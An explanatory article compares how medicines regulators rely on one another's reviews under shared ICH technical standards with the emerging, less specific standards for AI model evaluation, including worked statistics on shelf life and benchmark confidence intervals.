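# Common Technical Standards and Regulatory Reliance: From ICH Guidelines to AI Evaluation

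## How one regulator uses another's review

In most countries, a company may sell a medicine only after a government authority has reviewed the evidence that it works, that its harms are tolerable and that the factory can make it consistently. The company sends much the same dossier of evidence to every country where it hopes to sell. Reviewing it properly takes chemists, toxicologists, statisticians and physicians, and many countries employ too few of them. In August 2026, Mozambique became only the tenth country in Africa with a regulator that the World Health Organization (WHO) rates as stable and well functioning, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). Authorities with few reviewers, and some with many, therefore use reviews that another country has already done, a practice regulators call reliance.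 The question of whether to use another country's review now arises for artificial intelligence too, because a handful of governments test the most capable AI models while people nearly everywhere use them.

### Reliance and its neighbours

The usual definition of reliance comes from WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), Annex 10 of the organisation's Technical Report 1033. An authority practises reliance when it "gives significant weight to assessments performed by another regulatory authority" in reaching its own decision. Under the same definition, the authority stays independent and is responsible for what it decides. If Zambia's regulator relies on a European assessment to approve a medicine that later harms people, it cannot pass the blame to Europe. The regulator that uses the foreign assessment is the relying authority, and the one whose assessment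 it uses is the reference authority.

Recognition goes further than reliance because one authority accepts another's decision without doing any assessment of its own, usually under a binding law. In harmonisation, several countries make their technical guidelines uniform. Convergence is a voluntary process in which countries' requirements become more alike over time without becoming identical.

European Union member states recognise one another's decisions under a common body of law. Recognition is rare elsewhere. Among medium-sized and large regulators, only those of Mexico, the United Kingdom and New Zealand use it, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*.

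Reliance comes in degrees. At the lightest, as WHO describes it, the relying authority verifies only that the product is the one the reference authority reviewed. It may also check whether the reference authority's conclusions hold for its own patients, climate and law. It may do an abridged review, rereading some of the data alongside the reference authority's report. Several authorities may also divide a single review among themselves. Practice varies even within Africa. Of the six authorities in *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities*, Egypt, Ghana, South Africa and Zimbabwe use both verification and abridged review, while Tanzania does not use verification and Nigeria does not use abridged review.

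### One tablet, from Amsterdam to Lusaka

Lenacapavir, from the American company Gilead, protects people against HIV. Its main form is an injection that people need only twice a year. They also take a 300 mg tablet as a starting dose or to cover a gap between injections, according to *Lenacapavir Gilead*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) page on the product.

Gilead sent a dossier with its data and its case for the medicine to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) under EU-M4all, a scheme in which the agency works with WHO to review medicines for use outside the European Union. The agency's reviewers then wrote an assessment report judging both the data and the case. Gilead markets the same medicine inside the EU as Yeytuo. The public report on Yeytuo, EMA's *Assessment report* (2025), is 206 pages long and has separate parts on the active substance, the injection and the tablets, as well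 as a heading for inspections of the clinical trials. Inspectors also check factories against Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), the rules for how companies make medicines, and write separate reports.

The agency gave its positive opinion on 24 July 2025, according to EMA's *Lenacapavir Gilead (lenacapavir)* (2025). The opinion did not license the drug in Africa, where each country still had to decide. Most of the countries on Gilead's list used WHO's Collaborative Registration Procedure, which had 65 countries and the Caribbean Community as participants in November 2025, according to Roldão Santos's *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (2025). The company submits its dossier, in the Common Technical Document format that most large regulators share, to the countries it has chosen. An authority that agrees to use the procedure then gets the reference authority's full, unredacted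 reports through a secure website.

Under WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018), a company registering a new medicine normally sends a reduced dossier, with summaries of the animal and human studies. It provides the full study reports only if the country asks for them. Each country may reassess as much as it likes, but WHO gives fairly specific advice on where to look.

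| Question | What the relying authority has in hand | What WHO advises |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the same tablet? | The company's declaration, and a quality summary that the reference authority has validated | Check it |
| Will it keep in the local climate? | Stability data | Check them if local conditions differ |
| Do the label and the safety plan suit local use? | Labelling, a risk management plan, sometimes a "bridging report" on local relevance | Check them |
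| Does it work, and is it safe enough? | Study summaries and the full assessment report | Adopt the reference authority's conclusions |
| Does the factory follow GMP? | The inspection report | Read it at a desk; a visit is mostly unnecessary |
| Do samples pass laboratory tests? | The specifications that the reference authority approved | Skip testing before approval; sample at random afterwards |

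To count as the same product, a medicine must have the same formula, specifications and manufacturing site, down to the particular block or unit of the factory. A tablet from a second plant does not qualify, even if that plant has a clean inspection record. Climate needs a separate check because a tablet that lasts for years in Europe may not last in a hot, humid place. WHO did not reassess the underlying data for one medicine that already had a foreign approval, but it still asked the company for stability studies under hot and very humid conditions.

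The small country's regulator takes the rest of the review, which is most of it, on trust. It trusts that the reviewers in Amsterdam read the trial data correctly, that the trials took place as the company described, and that the factory inspectors knew what to look for.

Zambia approved lenacapavir on 4 November 2025, after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe followed on 19 November, after 18. These counts leave out some of the two regulators' work, because their experts had already contributed to the European assessment, according to allAfrica's *Lenacapavir Approved in Zambia and Zimbabwe in Record Time* (2025). EU-M4all reviews also consider conditions in the receiving countries from the outset, which leaves less to check locally. The median for 2025 was 111 working days, according to Roldão Santos, including the time that companies spend answering questions. The target for the authority's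 own share is 90 days, given as calendar days in the 2018 text and working days in the 2025 slides. South Africa took the application in March 2025, reviewed it in parallel with the EMA, and approved it at the end of October.

Many relying authorities read different documents from those in the table. In *Reliance into Action*, Colmagne Poulard, Ausborn and colleagues (2025) asked 42 companies which documents they submit when a country outside the EU relies on the EMA. The most common, in 92% of responses, was the certificate of a pharmaceutical product, a short official statement covering a medicine's approval, its marketing status and its makers' compliance with GMP. The dossier appeared in 83%. Eswatini's health ministry granted an import authorisation for lenacapavir. According to the University of Liverpool, it did so because a stringent foreign regulator had already approved the drug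 and WHO had prequalified it, meaning that WHO had cleared it for purchase by United Nations agencies.

Experts disagree about how much a relying authority needs to read. WHO said in 2018 that public versions of assessment and inspection reports normally lack the detail needed for a decision, so its procedure supplies the confidential versions. Colmagne Poulard and colleagues consider the public report, the approval letter and the GMP certificate, together with the dossier, a good basis for reliance. They work for the EMA and for drug companies, and over half of the companies they surveyed named the unredacted assessment report as a hurdle, so they have some interest in requiring fewer documents. They may still be right about a routine product reviewed by a regulator that the relying authority knows well.

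### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions and produces a score. It has four parts.

The model is a program that its developer has trained on very large amounts of text and other data. It answers requests, and many models now also write and run code, search the web and operate other software. The tasks are the test items. A test of hacking ability might use a hundred deliberately insecure computers, each with a secret file that the model must find. A test of a tendency, such as helping with dangerous requests, might use several hundred such requests. The protocol covers the whole procedure: the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, the time or money it may spend, the number of attempts at each task, and how a person or another program marks the result. The score summarizes the marks, often as the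 share of tasks the model solved.

The test protocol can change a model's score a lot. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each exercise on any one attempt. If it gets one attempt per exercise, its expected score is 30%. If it gets five independent attempts and an exercise counts as solved when any of them succeeds, its expected score on the same hundred exercises is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one describes a user who tries once, and the higher one describes a patient attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked. The score also depends on how much effort evaluators put into capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what the model can do. A foreign official who is told only that the model scored 30%, and not how it was tested, therefore learns very little.

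Developers run most of these tests, on their own models, before and after release. The findings sometimes change what a company does. After Anthropic discovered that its Mythos model could find severe vulnerabilities in every major web browser and operating system, it gave the unreleased model to selected organisations so they could secure their software, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site. Independent evaluators such as the American nonprofit METR also test models, generally with the developer's cooperation.

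Government institutes are the closest thing to a reference authority in AI evaluation. Britain and the United States set up the first two in 2023, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts eleven jurisdictions that now have one or something similar. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which governments founded in November 2024 to develop shared ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it changed its name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement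 and evaluations driven forward*.

That leaves most of the world's states without a testing body, and they want to rely on others' reviews for much the same reasons as Zambia. A ministry may have to decide whether hospitals or tax offices can use a model, or whether banks should prepare for a new kind of attack. To test the model itself, it would need specialists, computing power and, for anything unreleased, the developer's permission, which a country with a small market has little leverage to obtain. Often an institute in London or Washington has already examined the same model, and risks such as a web browser vulnerability matter in Lusaka too.

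Some of the work would remain local, as it does with the tablet. The ministry would have to confirm that the version on offer is the one the institute tested, with the same safeguards. This is harder than matching a factory block because developers can update a model without shipping anything. The ministry might also want results in its own languages. AI evaluation is also a younger science than drug testing. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, warns that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate how models perform in the real world.

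### The claim, and what a standard can fix

The claim under examination is that medicines regulators can rely on one another because their reviews follow common technical standards, and that until AI evaluation has such standards, no state can soundly rely on another's findings about a model.

WHO's 2018 procedure uses reports from "stringent regulatory authorities", a term WHO defined by connection to the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), the body in which regulators and industry agree on technical guidelines. An authority qualified if, before 23 October 2015, it was an ICH member or observer, or had a binding recognition agreement with a member. For years, then, WHO decided which regulators to trust by their connection to the body that wrote the standards. It is now bringing into the procedure authorities that it has evaluated and listed itself. Sachdeva (2024), in *A review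 of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition*, however, calls trust the only prerequisite for reliance. WHO counts common standards among the important enablers, but accepts that an authority can rely on another whose standards differ.

The word "standard" covers several things, and reliance might need only some of them. A standard can fix how people carry out a test, such as the temperature and humidity at which a company stores a tablet during a stability study, or the number of attempts a model gets at each exercise. It can fix how they report the test, so that a reader in another country knows where to find those details and notices if one is missing. It can also govern the people who do the work. GMP does this, as do the parallel rules for laboratories and clinical trials, because a reader cannot tell from a tidy report whether the technician kept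 honest records.

Finally, a standard can set how much evidence is enough. Two regulators may agree on every measurement in the lenacapavir trials and still disagree about whether the benefit justifies the risk. WHO lists differences in such evidentiary standards as a possible barrier to reliance. Similarly, two governments may agree that a model's hacking score of 30% is accurate but disagree about whether to allow its release.

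## What ICH guidelines fix about testing medicines

In the 1980s, a company that wanted to sell a medicine in the United States, Europe and Japan often had to run much the same study more than once, because each authority had its own testing rules. For a drug that people would use for years, European rules accepted a six-month safety study in dogs, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, generally expected twelve months. A company with a good six-month study might therefore have to dose a second group of dogs, even if the FDA didn't doubt the first result. In 1998 ICH settled on nine months for most drugs, although Europe continued to accept six.

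Regulators and drug companies from the three regions founded ICH in April 1990. ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* lists preventing unnecessary duplicate clinical trials and reducing animal testing among its purposes. By its 30th anniversary, ICH had issued nearly 70 guidelines. In its foreword to *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), a draft ICH guideline it released for comment, FDA credits ICH with substantially reducing duplicate studies on people. That is probably right, but FDA is a founding member of ICH and gives no figures.

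ICH sorts its guidelines into four families. Quality guidelines (Q) cover the medicine as a manufactured product, including its ingredients, impurities and shelf life. Safety guidelines (S) cover laboratory and animal studies, which look for poisoning, cancer or harm to a fetus. Efficacy guidelines (E) cover studies in people, including side effects, so the safety of trial patients comes under E, not S. Multidisciplinary guidelines (M) cover topics that span the other families, such as the Common Technical Document and MedDRA, a shared dictionary of medical terms for reporting side effects. Some guidelines, such as Q7 on the manufacture of active ingredients and E6 on clinical trials, are mainly rules of conduct for the people and organisations doing the work, rather than test methods.

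### A stability study, step by step

Stability testing is one of the areas ICH guidelines cover in most detail. A stability study measures how a medicine's quality changes over time under heat, moisture and light, and the company uses the results to set an expiry date. ICH released its first guideline on the subject, Q1A, in 1993, according to *Convergence* (2025), a conference report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

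ICH adopted a consolidated guideline on stability testing, called Q1, at its meeting in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026 and published it on 26 November, according to GMP Publishing's *The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline*. It replaces Q1A to Q1F and Q5C, which covers biological medicines. RAPS reports in *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026) that the final text differs from the April 2025 draft in several ways. The draft's main numbers for temperate climates were already in the 2003 version of Q1A, so ICH probably did not change them.

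Suppose a company has a new tablet with a chemically made active ingredient that will be stored at room temperature. Under the draft, the company makes three batches for the study. At least two must be pilot scale or larger, which for tablets conventionally means a tenth of a production batch or 100,000 tablets, whichever is more. The company packages the tablets as it plans to sell them, because they may age differently in a foil blister than in a plastic bottle.

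For the long-term study, the laboratory stores some of the packs at 25°C and 60% relative humidity, with a tolerance of two degrees and five percentage points. Others spend six months at 40°C and 75% humidity, where they age faster. The laboratory tests the long-term samples at the start, every three months in the first year, every six months in the second and once a year after that, until the end of the proposed shelf life. To apply for approval, the company needs at least twelve months of long-term results and six months of results from the hotter conditions. For a generic copy of an existing drug, six months of each is enough.

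The draft even covers short temperature spikes from opening the chamber door, which it treats as unavoidable and unimportant. If the chamber stays outside its limits for more than 24 hours, the company has to describe this in the study report and assess the effect.

At each test, the laboratory measures any property that might change and might matter, such as the amount of active ingredient, the breakdown products, the colour and how quickly the tablet dissolves. A 5% change in the amount of active ingredient from its starting value counts as a "significant change", as does a failure to meet the specification for breakdown products. If a significant change occurs at 40°C, a company whose long-term study is at 25°C must also run a study at 30°C.

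Setting the shelf life takes some arithmetic. In an invented example, the specification allows no more than 0.5% of a certain breakdown product. It starts at 0.10% in all three batches and grows by 0.01 percentage points a month over the first year's five tests. A straight line through the results reaches 0.5% after 40 months. But measurements always scatter a little, and the true line might be steeper. The company therefore calculates an upper 95% confidence limit for the average and finds the month in which that limit crosses 0.5%. If the measurements scatter around the lines with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, the upper limit for each batch at month *t* is:

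0.10 + 0.01*t* + 1.83 × 0.02 × √(1/5 + (*t* − 6)²/90)

The first two terms are the line, and the rest is the allowance for error, in which 1.83 is the standard statistical multiplier for this number of measurements. The allowance grows as *t* moves away from month 6, the midpoint of the tests, because a small error in the slope has a larger effect further from the midpoint. The upper limit reaches 0.5% after about 30 months.

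The company still cannot claim 30 months, because the draft also limits how far anyone may extrapolate beyond the real data. The limit depends mainly on how the tablet held up in the hotter chambers. The limits below are for a chemically made medicine kept at room temperature, with twelve months of long-term data and suitable supporting evidence.

| Result in the hotter chambers | Long-term data | Longest shelf life |
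|---|---|---|
| No significant change at 40°C | Almost no change, or a statistical analysis that supports the claim | 24 months |
| No significant change at 40°C | Some change, without a statistical analysis | 18 months |
| Significant change at 40°C but not at 30°C | Statistical analysis supports the claim | 18 months |
| Significant change at 40°C but not at 30°C | No statistical analysis | 15 months |
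| Significant change at both | Any | 12 months |

The tablet in the example would get a shelf life of 24 months if it remained stable at 40°C. The company would continue the study after approval to check that the tablet lasts through the second year as predicted. Biological medicines such as antibodies break down less predictably, so their makers generally need measured data for the whole proposed shelf life.

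### The same tablet in a hotter country

The 2003 guideline covered applications in the United States, Europe and Japan, where 25°C and 60% humidity reasonably approximate the conditions in a cupboard. In the same year, ICH published a separate guideline for hot countries, Q1F, which used 65% humidity. Southeast Asian countries, among others, decided that this was too dry for their climates and adopted 75%. ICH withdrew Q1F in 2006 and left the matter to WHO and the regions.

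The draft consolidated guideline addresses the subject again and covers all four of WHO's climatic zones, with zone IV split in two.

| Zone | Climate | Standard long-term study |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Temperate, subtropical and Mediterranean | 25°C, 60% humidity |
| III | Hot and dry | 30°C, 35% humidity |
| IVa | Hot and humid | 30°C, 65% humidity |
| IVb | Hot and very humid | 30°C, 75% humidity |

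This may be the most useful change in Q1 for reliance, although it is not the largest. The draft also covers vaccines, gene therapies and medicines combined with a device, and it has an annex on predicting stability with mathematical models. It is five times as long as the 2003 guideline, according to RAPS. Regulators now have to implement the final version, and for a while they may work from different editions. When the Egyptian Drug Authority adopted ICH's quality guidelines in May 2026, its *Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines* (2026) still listed the old Q1A to Q1F series.

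Stability data for harsher climates can also be used for milder ones. Under the draft, a regulator in a temperate country can accept a study at 30°C and 75% humidity, so a single study can support the shelf life in both Oslo and Jakarta. A study at 25°C and 60% humidity is not enough to establish the shelf life in Jakarta, which is in zone IVb.

Under a common assumption about how heat speeds up chemical breakdown (an activation energy of about 83 kilojoules per mole), the reaction in the example would run about 1.7 times as fast at 30°C as at 25°C. With the same scatter in the measurements, the upper confidence limit would cross 0.5% after about 20 months instead of 30. The European expiry date of 24 months would then be about four months too late, and the extra humidity could speed up the breakdown further.

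The European report lacks the data the regulator in Jakarta needs, because nobody kept the tablets at 30°C and 75% humidity for long enough. The six months of data at 40°C provide some warning of problems, but under the standard approach a company sets the shelf life from long-term data at the local condition and uses the hotter chamber only to justify a limited extension. If the company has not started a study at the local condition, a new medicine needs another twelve months of testing. This is why WHO still asked for stability studies in the case described earlier.

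Companies could avoid the problem by testing everything at 30°C and 75% relative humidity from the start. But some medicines would not last as long under those conditions, so the company would have to accept a shorter shelf life, improve the packaging or change the formula. A company that expects to make most of its money in Europe and the United States has little reason to do this for a small tropical market.

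Packaging can narrow the gap. Moisture cannot get through a sealed glass container or a blister with aluminium on both sides, so only the chamber's temperature matters, not its humidity. Water-based medicines in plastic bottles have the opposite problem from tablets, because they lose water through the plastic, and they lose it faster in dry air. A reviewer can partly convert one country's water-loss data into another's, because the rate of loss is roughly proportional to how far the air is from saturation. A bottle in air at 40% humidity should therefore lose water 1.5 times as fast as one in air at 60%, since (100 − 40)/(100 − 60) = 1.5. The draft gives this formula as an illustration, and the company still has to measure the ratio for its own bottle.

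### Guidelines that leave more to judgement

Few ICH guidelines are as specific as Q1. E9, from 1998, covers the statistics of clinical trials and consists mostly of principles. A company should choose its main outcome before the trial starts and settle its method of analysis before anyone sees which patients received the drug. The analysis should normally include every patient assigned to a treatment, even those who stopped taking it. But E9 doesn't set fixed requirements like Q1's three batches and twelve months. The company decides how many patients to enrol, what to measure, how long to follow people and what to assume about those who drop out, and it has to defend these decisions to the regulator. A stricter guideline would be hard to write because trials of painkillers and cancer drugs have little in common.

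These decisions can change the result considerably. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients in a diabetes trial reach their blood sugar target, but 100 of those 600 also took a second drug because the first was not working well enough. The success rate is 60% if the company counts everyone who reached the target, and 50% if it counts the need for a second drug as a failure. The 60% rate measures how often patients reach the target when doctors start them on the drug and then add others as they see fit, while the 50% rate measures how often the drug is enough by itself.

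ICH dealt with this problem in an addendum to E9, which it finalised at a meeting in Singapore in 2019, as Citeline's *Differences Put Aside As ICH Finalizes Guide On Post Approval Changes* reported. Under the addendum, a company has to define what it is trying to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand, including how it will account for patients who stop the drug or take another. A foreign reviewer who sees 60% can therefore find out what the figure means, but because ICH did not pick one estimand for everybody, the reviewer may think that 50% was the number to look at.

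E5, also from 1998, covers whether a trial in one population can support approval in another. A medicine's effects can differ between populations because of physical factors such as genes, weight and kidney function, or external ones such as diet, medical practice and the other medicines people take. For example, at the same dose of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, Asian patients have about twice as much of it in their blood as white patients, and the American label recommends starting Asian patients at 5 mg, the lowest dose.

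Under E5, a regulator considers how sensitive a drug is to such differences. A drug with a wide gap between the effective dose and the harmful one is less worrying than a drug with a narrow gap. If the regulator still has doubts, it can ask for a bridging study, a smaller trial in its own population that may let it use the foreign results without repeating the whole programme. (The "bridging report" in WHO's procedure is a written document about local relevance, not a new trial.) E5 does not set a numerical threshold for when a difference matters. A doubled blood level might call for a lower dose of one drug and make no practical difference with another.

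So the regulator in Jakarta is in a better position on shelf life than on clinical data. It knows which shelf-life study is missing and what conditions the chamber should have, but it first has to decide whether any clinical data is missing.

ICH later tried to prevent the difficulty. Its 2017 guideline E17 covers how to plan a single trial across several regions. ICH intended it to make such trials easier for regulators to accept, both inside and outside its own regions. A regulator with some of its own patients in the trial has less need to guess how the medicine will work in its population, though there may be too few of them to show a difference.

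### What a foreign reviewer can tell

Suppose a reviewer in Jakarta reads that a company set a tablet's European shelf life at 24 months under Q1, using twelve months of data on three batches stored at 25°C and 60% humidity. She knows how often the laboratory should have tested the tablets and what would have counted as a significant change. She also knows that the second year is an extrapolation and that the study does not cover her own climate. If the report covers only two batches, or has no results for month nine, she will notice and can ask why.

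The company may have a good answer. Companies can depart from the standard design if they justify it, and FDA says its guidance does not bind them. But without a common method, the reviewer might not have known that two batches was unusual, and she would have had to judge each study's design from scratch. Inspectors still have to check whether the technicians really tested the tablets in month nine.

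She may also disagree with the European reviewers about the shelf life, even for a temperate climate. Under the draft, 24 months is the most a company can claim from such data with the standard method. A more cautious regulator could allow 18 months based on the same results until the second year's data arrive, and both regulators would have followed the guideline. The guidelines fix less about clinical trials, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

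## How far AI evaluators agree on test methods

AI evaluators agree on most of the steps in a good test but on very few of the numbers to use in it. A foreign reviewer who reads that an institute followed the leading guidance knows that it chose a number of attempts per question, had a reason for the choice and kept a record. She still has to find out that number, unlike a reader of a Q1 study.

### What the institutes have agreed

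Members of the Network met in San Diego in December 2025 to look for common ground, and in February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and five open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises them. The members agreed that an evaluator should decide what a test is for before running it, and describe the method well enough for others to repeat it. The set-up should suit the purpose, whether that is to find the best a model can do or what an ordinary user would get from it. The evaluator should also check the results for faults, for instance by reading the model's transcripts, and estimate the uncertainty. The remaining points of agreement concern languages and cultures, separate reporting of each evaluation, and headline findings that a non-specialist can follow.

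These principles are about as specific as E9. An institute could satisfy all eight whether it ran one attempt per question or fifty. The members left harder questions open, including what an evaluator with little money should do first, how much to disclose, and how to test a whole product, with its filters and search tools, rather than the model alone. The American standards agency NIST, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the consensus "preliminary" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

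NIST had already released a more detailed text, NIST AI 800-2, which it announced on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It describes voluntary practices for tests in which software gives a model a fixed list of questions and marks the answers. NIST took comments until 31 March. The text still appears to be a draft, and the Network cited it as one in July. Its statistical companion, NIST AI 800-3, came out in February as a finished report.

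The Network completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting. *Best Practice* builds on NIST AI 800-2 and is meant for third-party evaluators, organisations that test other people's models, often on a small budget.

### From a question to a score

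Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level chemistry questions. Under the Network's procedure, she first defines the construct, which is the ability the test should measure. She writes down what counts as graduate-level chemistry and what she is excluding, such as laboratory skills. If the ability has separable parts, such as recalling facts and doing calculations, she measures each separately, because a model could be strong at one and weak at the other.

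Next she looks for a benchmark, a ready-made set of questions with a way of marking the answers. Inspect and Moonshot, the British and Singaporean software packages for running evaluations, include many benchmarks. She reads some of the questions and checks what others know about their quality. If every leading model already answers nearly every question correctly, the benchmark is "saturated" and its scores don't show which model is better. She settles on one with 400 questions.

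She then designs the protocol. The Network holds that every model's answers should be marked the same way. It allows the prompt wording and settings to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another.

The evaluator experiments to find good wording and settings, and almost the only numbers in the Network's document are for this step. She uses two to five questions to try things out by hand, 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the score she will report. With 400 questions, that could be 4, 296 and 100. She does not look at the last 100 until she has finished tuning.

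Choosing a prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another keeps luck from inflating the result. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, however the prompt is worded, and an evaluator tries 20 wordings on the same hundred questions. The scores will vary around 80 with a standard deviation of 4, and the best will typically be about 87. The extra 7 points are due to chance, so the same prompt would score about 80 on a hundred new questions.

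This protection makes the final score less precise. A score of 83% on all 400 questions would have a margin of error of about four points either way, but the margin is about twice as wide on the hundred she kept for the end. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with many thousands of questions could tune on a much smaller share.

She also records her settings, including the reasoning effort, which is roughly how much work the model does before it answers a question, and the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. More effort usually raises both the score and the cost. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how servers group requests. She notes which company's servers ran the model, since the same model can perform differently on different ones, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Because the answers vary, she asks the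 model each question several times, and the number of repeats depends on her budget.

Software marks the answers. If they are open-ended, the marker is often another AI model with a marking scheme, and the evaluator has to compare a representative sample of its marks with human ones because marking errors can distort the scores. If the AI marker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones, a model that is right 20% of the time will score 27%, and a model that is right 90% of the time will score 86.5%. This reduces the gap between them from 70 points to 59.5, and adding more questions will not restore it.

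Throughout, she starts with small runs to catch bugs and compares early results with the developer's published scores. She keeps full logs of the questions, answers and marks, and records the model version and code, so that another institute could try to repeat her test.

| Choice | Shelf life under the Q1 draft | Automated test under the Network's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Three batches | As many questions as the statistics call for and the budget allows |
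| Repetition | Every three months in the first year, then less often | Several attempts per question |
| Conditions | 25°C and 60% humidity for a temperate climate | Settings that suit the objective, with a record of them |
| Marking | A 5% change in the active ingredient is significant | A scoring rule that suits the objective; human checks on AI markers |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence limit | A standard error or an interval |
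| Furthest conclusion | 24 months of shelf life from 12 months of data | Outside the document's scope |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Network. ICH's current stability guideline came 33 years after its first, while the Network's document is five months old and has to cover tests of almost any ability.

### What the document leaves out

The Network limited the document to automated tests, mostly of capability, that others have already built. It left out agentic evaluations, in which a model works through a long task with tools, and safeguard tests, in which people try to get past a model's refusals. It also excluded propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave, expert assessments of whether a model can do specialist work, and human-uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search. The document doesn't cover how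 to interpret results either.

Most of what an official would want to know about a dangerous capability falls under these headings. For example, an official might fear that a model could help somebody make a chemical weapon. A hundred chemistry questions show whether the model knows the theory. An uplift study would show whether a person with little training gets further with the model than without it. An agentic test would show whether the model could plan the work and order the ingredients by itself, and a safeguard test would show how easily a determined user could get it to help. Two institutes could follow the Network's procedure exactly and agree that the model scores 83% on the questions, but still disagree about whether that score is alarming and have no common method for the other three tests.

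The part evaluators agree on is still useful, because an institute can use a cheap automated test to decide where to spend money on harder ones. A model that fails most of the questions is probably a poor chemistry adviser, provided that the evaluator tried hard enough to get good answers from it. The Network recommends automated tests, alongside human review, for this kind of screening. It chose to cover them because new evaluators will probably run them first, and it refers readers to other sources, such as METR's protocol for testing agents. UK AISI says the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

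Uplift studies will be harder to standardise. If 20 of 100 volunteers succeed at a laboratory task with only the internet, and 30 of another 100 succeed with the model as well, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22, so even 200 people are too few to rule out that the model made no difference. Evaluators also have to decide how skilled the volunteers should be and how long they get.

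American agencies have started to fill some of these gaps. On 24 November 2026, NIST released a draft on uplift studies, open for comment until 22 February, according to *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI). In October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks produced with the American institute, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework for hacking in the summer, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. These are one country's projects, and a method can miss conditions elsewhere, as the humidity setting in Q1F shows. The Network's members agree that safeguards may work differently in different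 languages.

### How far a score can move

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI Safety Institute on the website of the industry ministry, ISED, gives an example of uncertainty in test results. A model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Readers usually want to know how it would do on other questions of the same kind, and the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy is 74% to 89%.

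The textbook formula gives a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or 3.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.4 points and an interval of 76 to 90. The Canadian figures match a refinement called the Wilson interval, which works better for scores near 0 or 100%. It first moves the score slightly towards 50%:

(0.83 + 1.96²/200) / (1 + 1.96²/100) = 0.818

It then allows 7.3 points either way, which gives 74 to 89.

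By the same method, a second model with 87 correct answers has an interval of 79 to 92. The two intervals overlap, and the Canadian institute warns that there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. Overlap is a rough test, and comparing the models question by question is a better one. But even if the second model got everything right that the first did, plus four more, the evidence would be weak, because four disagreements between equally good models would all favour the same model one time in eight. If each model answered a separate set of questions, an evaluator would need about 600 questions per model for a gap between 83% and 87% to be statistically significant.

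How wide the interval should be depends on the claim. NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", or performance on these exact questions, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on all questions like them. If a model gets the same 83 of 100 questions right every time, its benchmark accuracy is 83% with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from 74% to 89%. Only new questions would narrow that range. If the model instead has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly, running the test five times cuts the margin to about three points.

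Both patterns occur to some degree in real results. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of puzzles, one about simple tables of data and one about logical fallacies. The models were fairly consistent when they repeated a table puzzle, and their errors were concentrated more in particular puzzles. Their answers changed more when they repeated a fallacy puzzle. A user could therefore learn which table puzzles not to give the models, but would have more trouble predicting when they would get a fallacy puzzle wrong.

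None of these intervals accounts for differences in set-up. The hypothetical model in the earlier hacking example solved 30% of its exercises with one attempt at each and 83% with five. With a hundred exercises, the intervals would be about 22% to 40% and 74% to 89%, a gap of 34 percentage points.

Test results also depend on chance and on how instructions are worded. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic across more than 500 benchmark runs. The same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. Agents often handled real faults such as server timeouts well, but could fail when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. The researchers ran each task five times and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They call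 their findings preliminary, and the models date from early 2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent.

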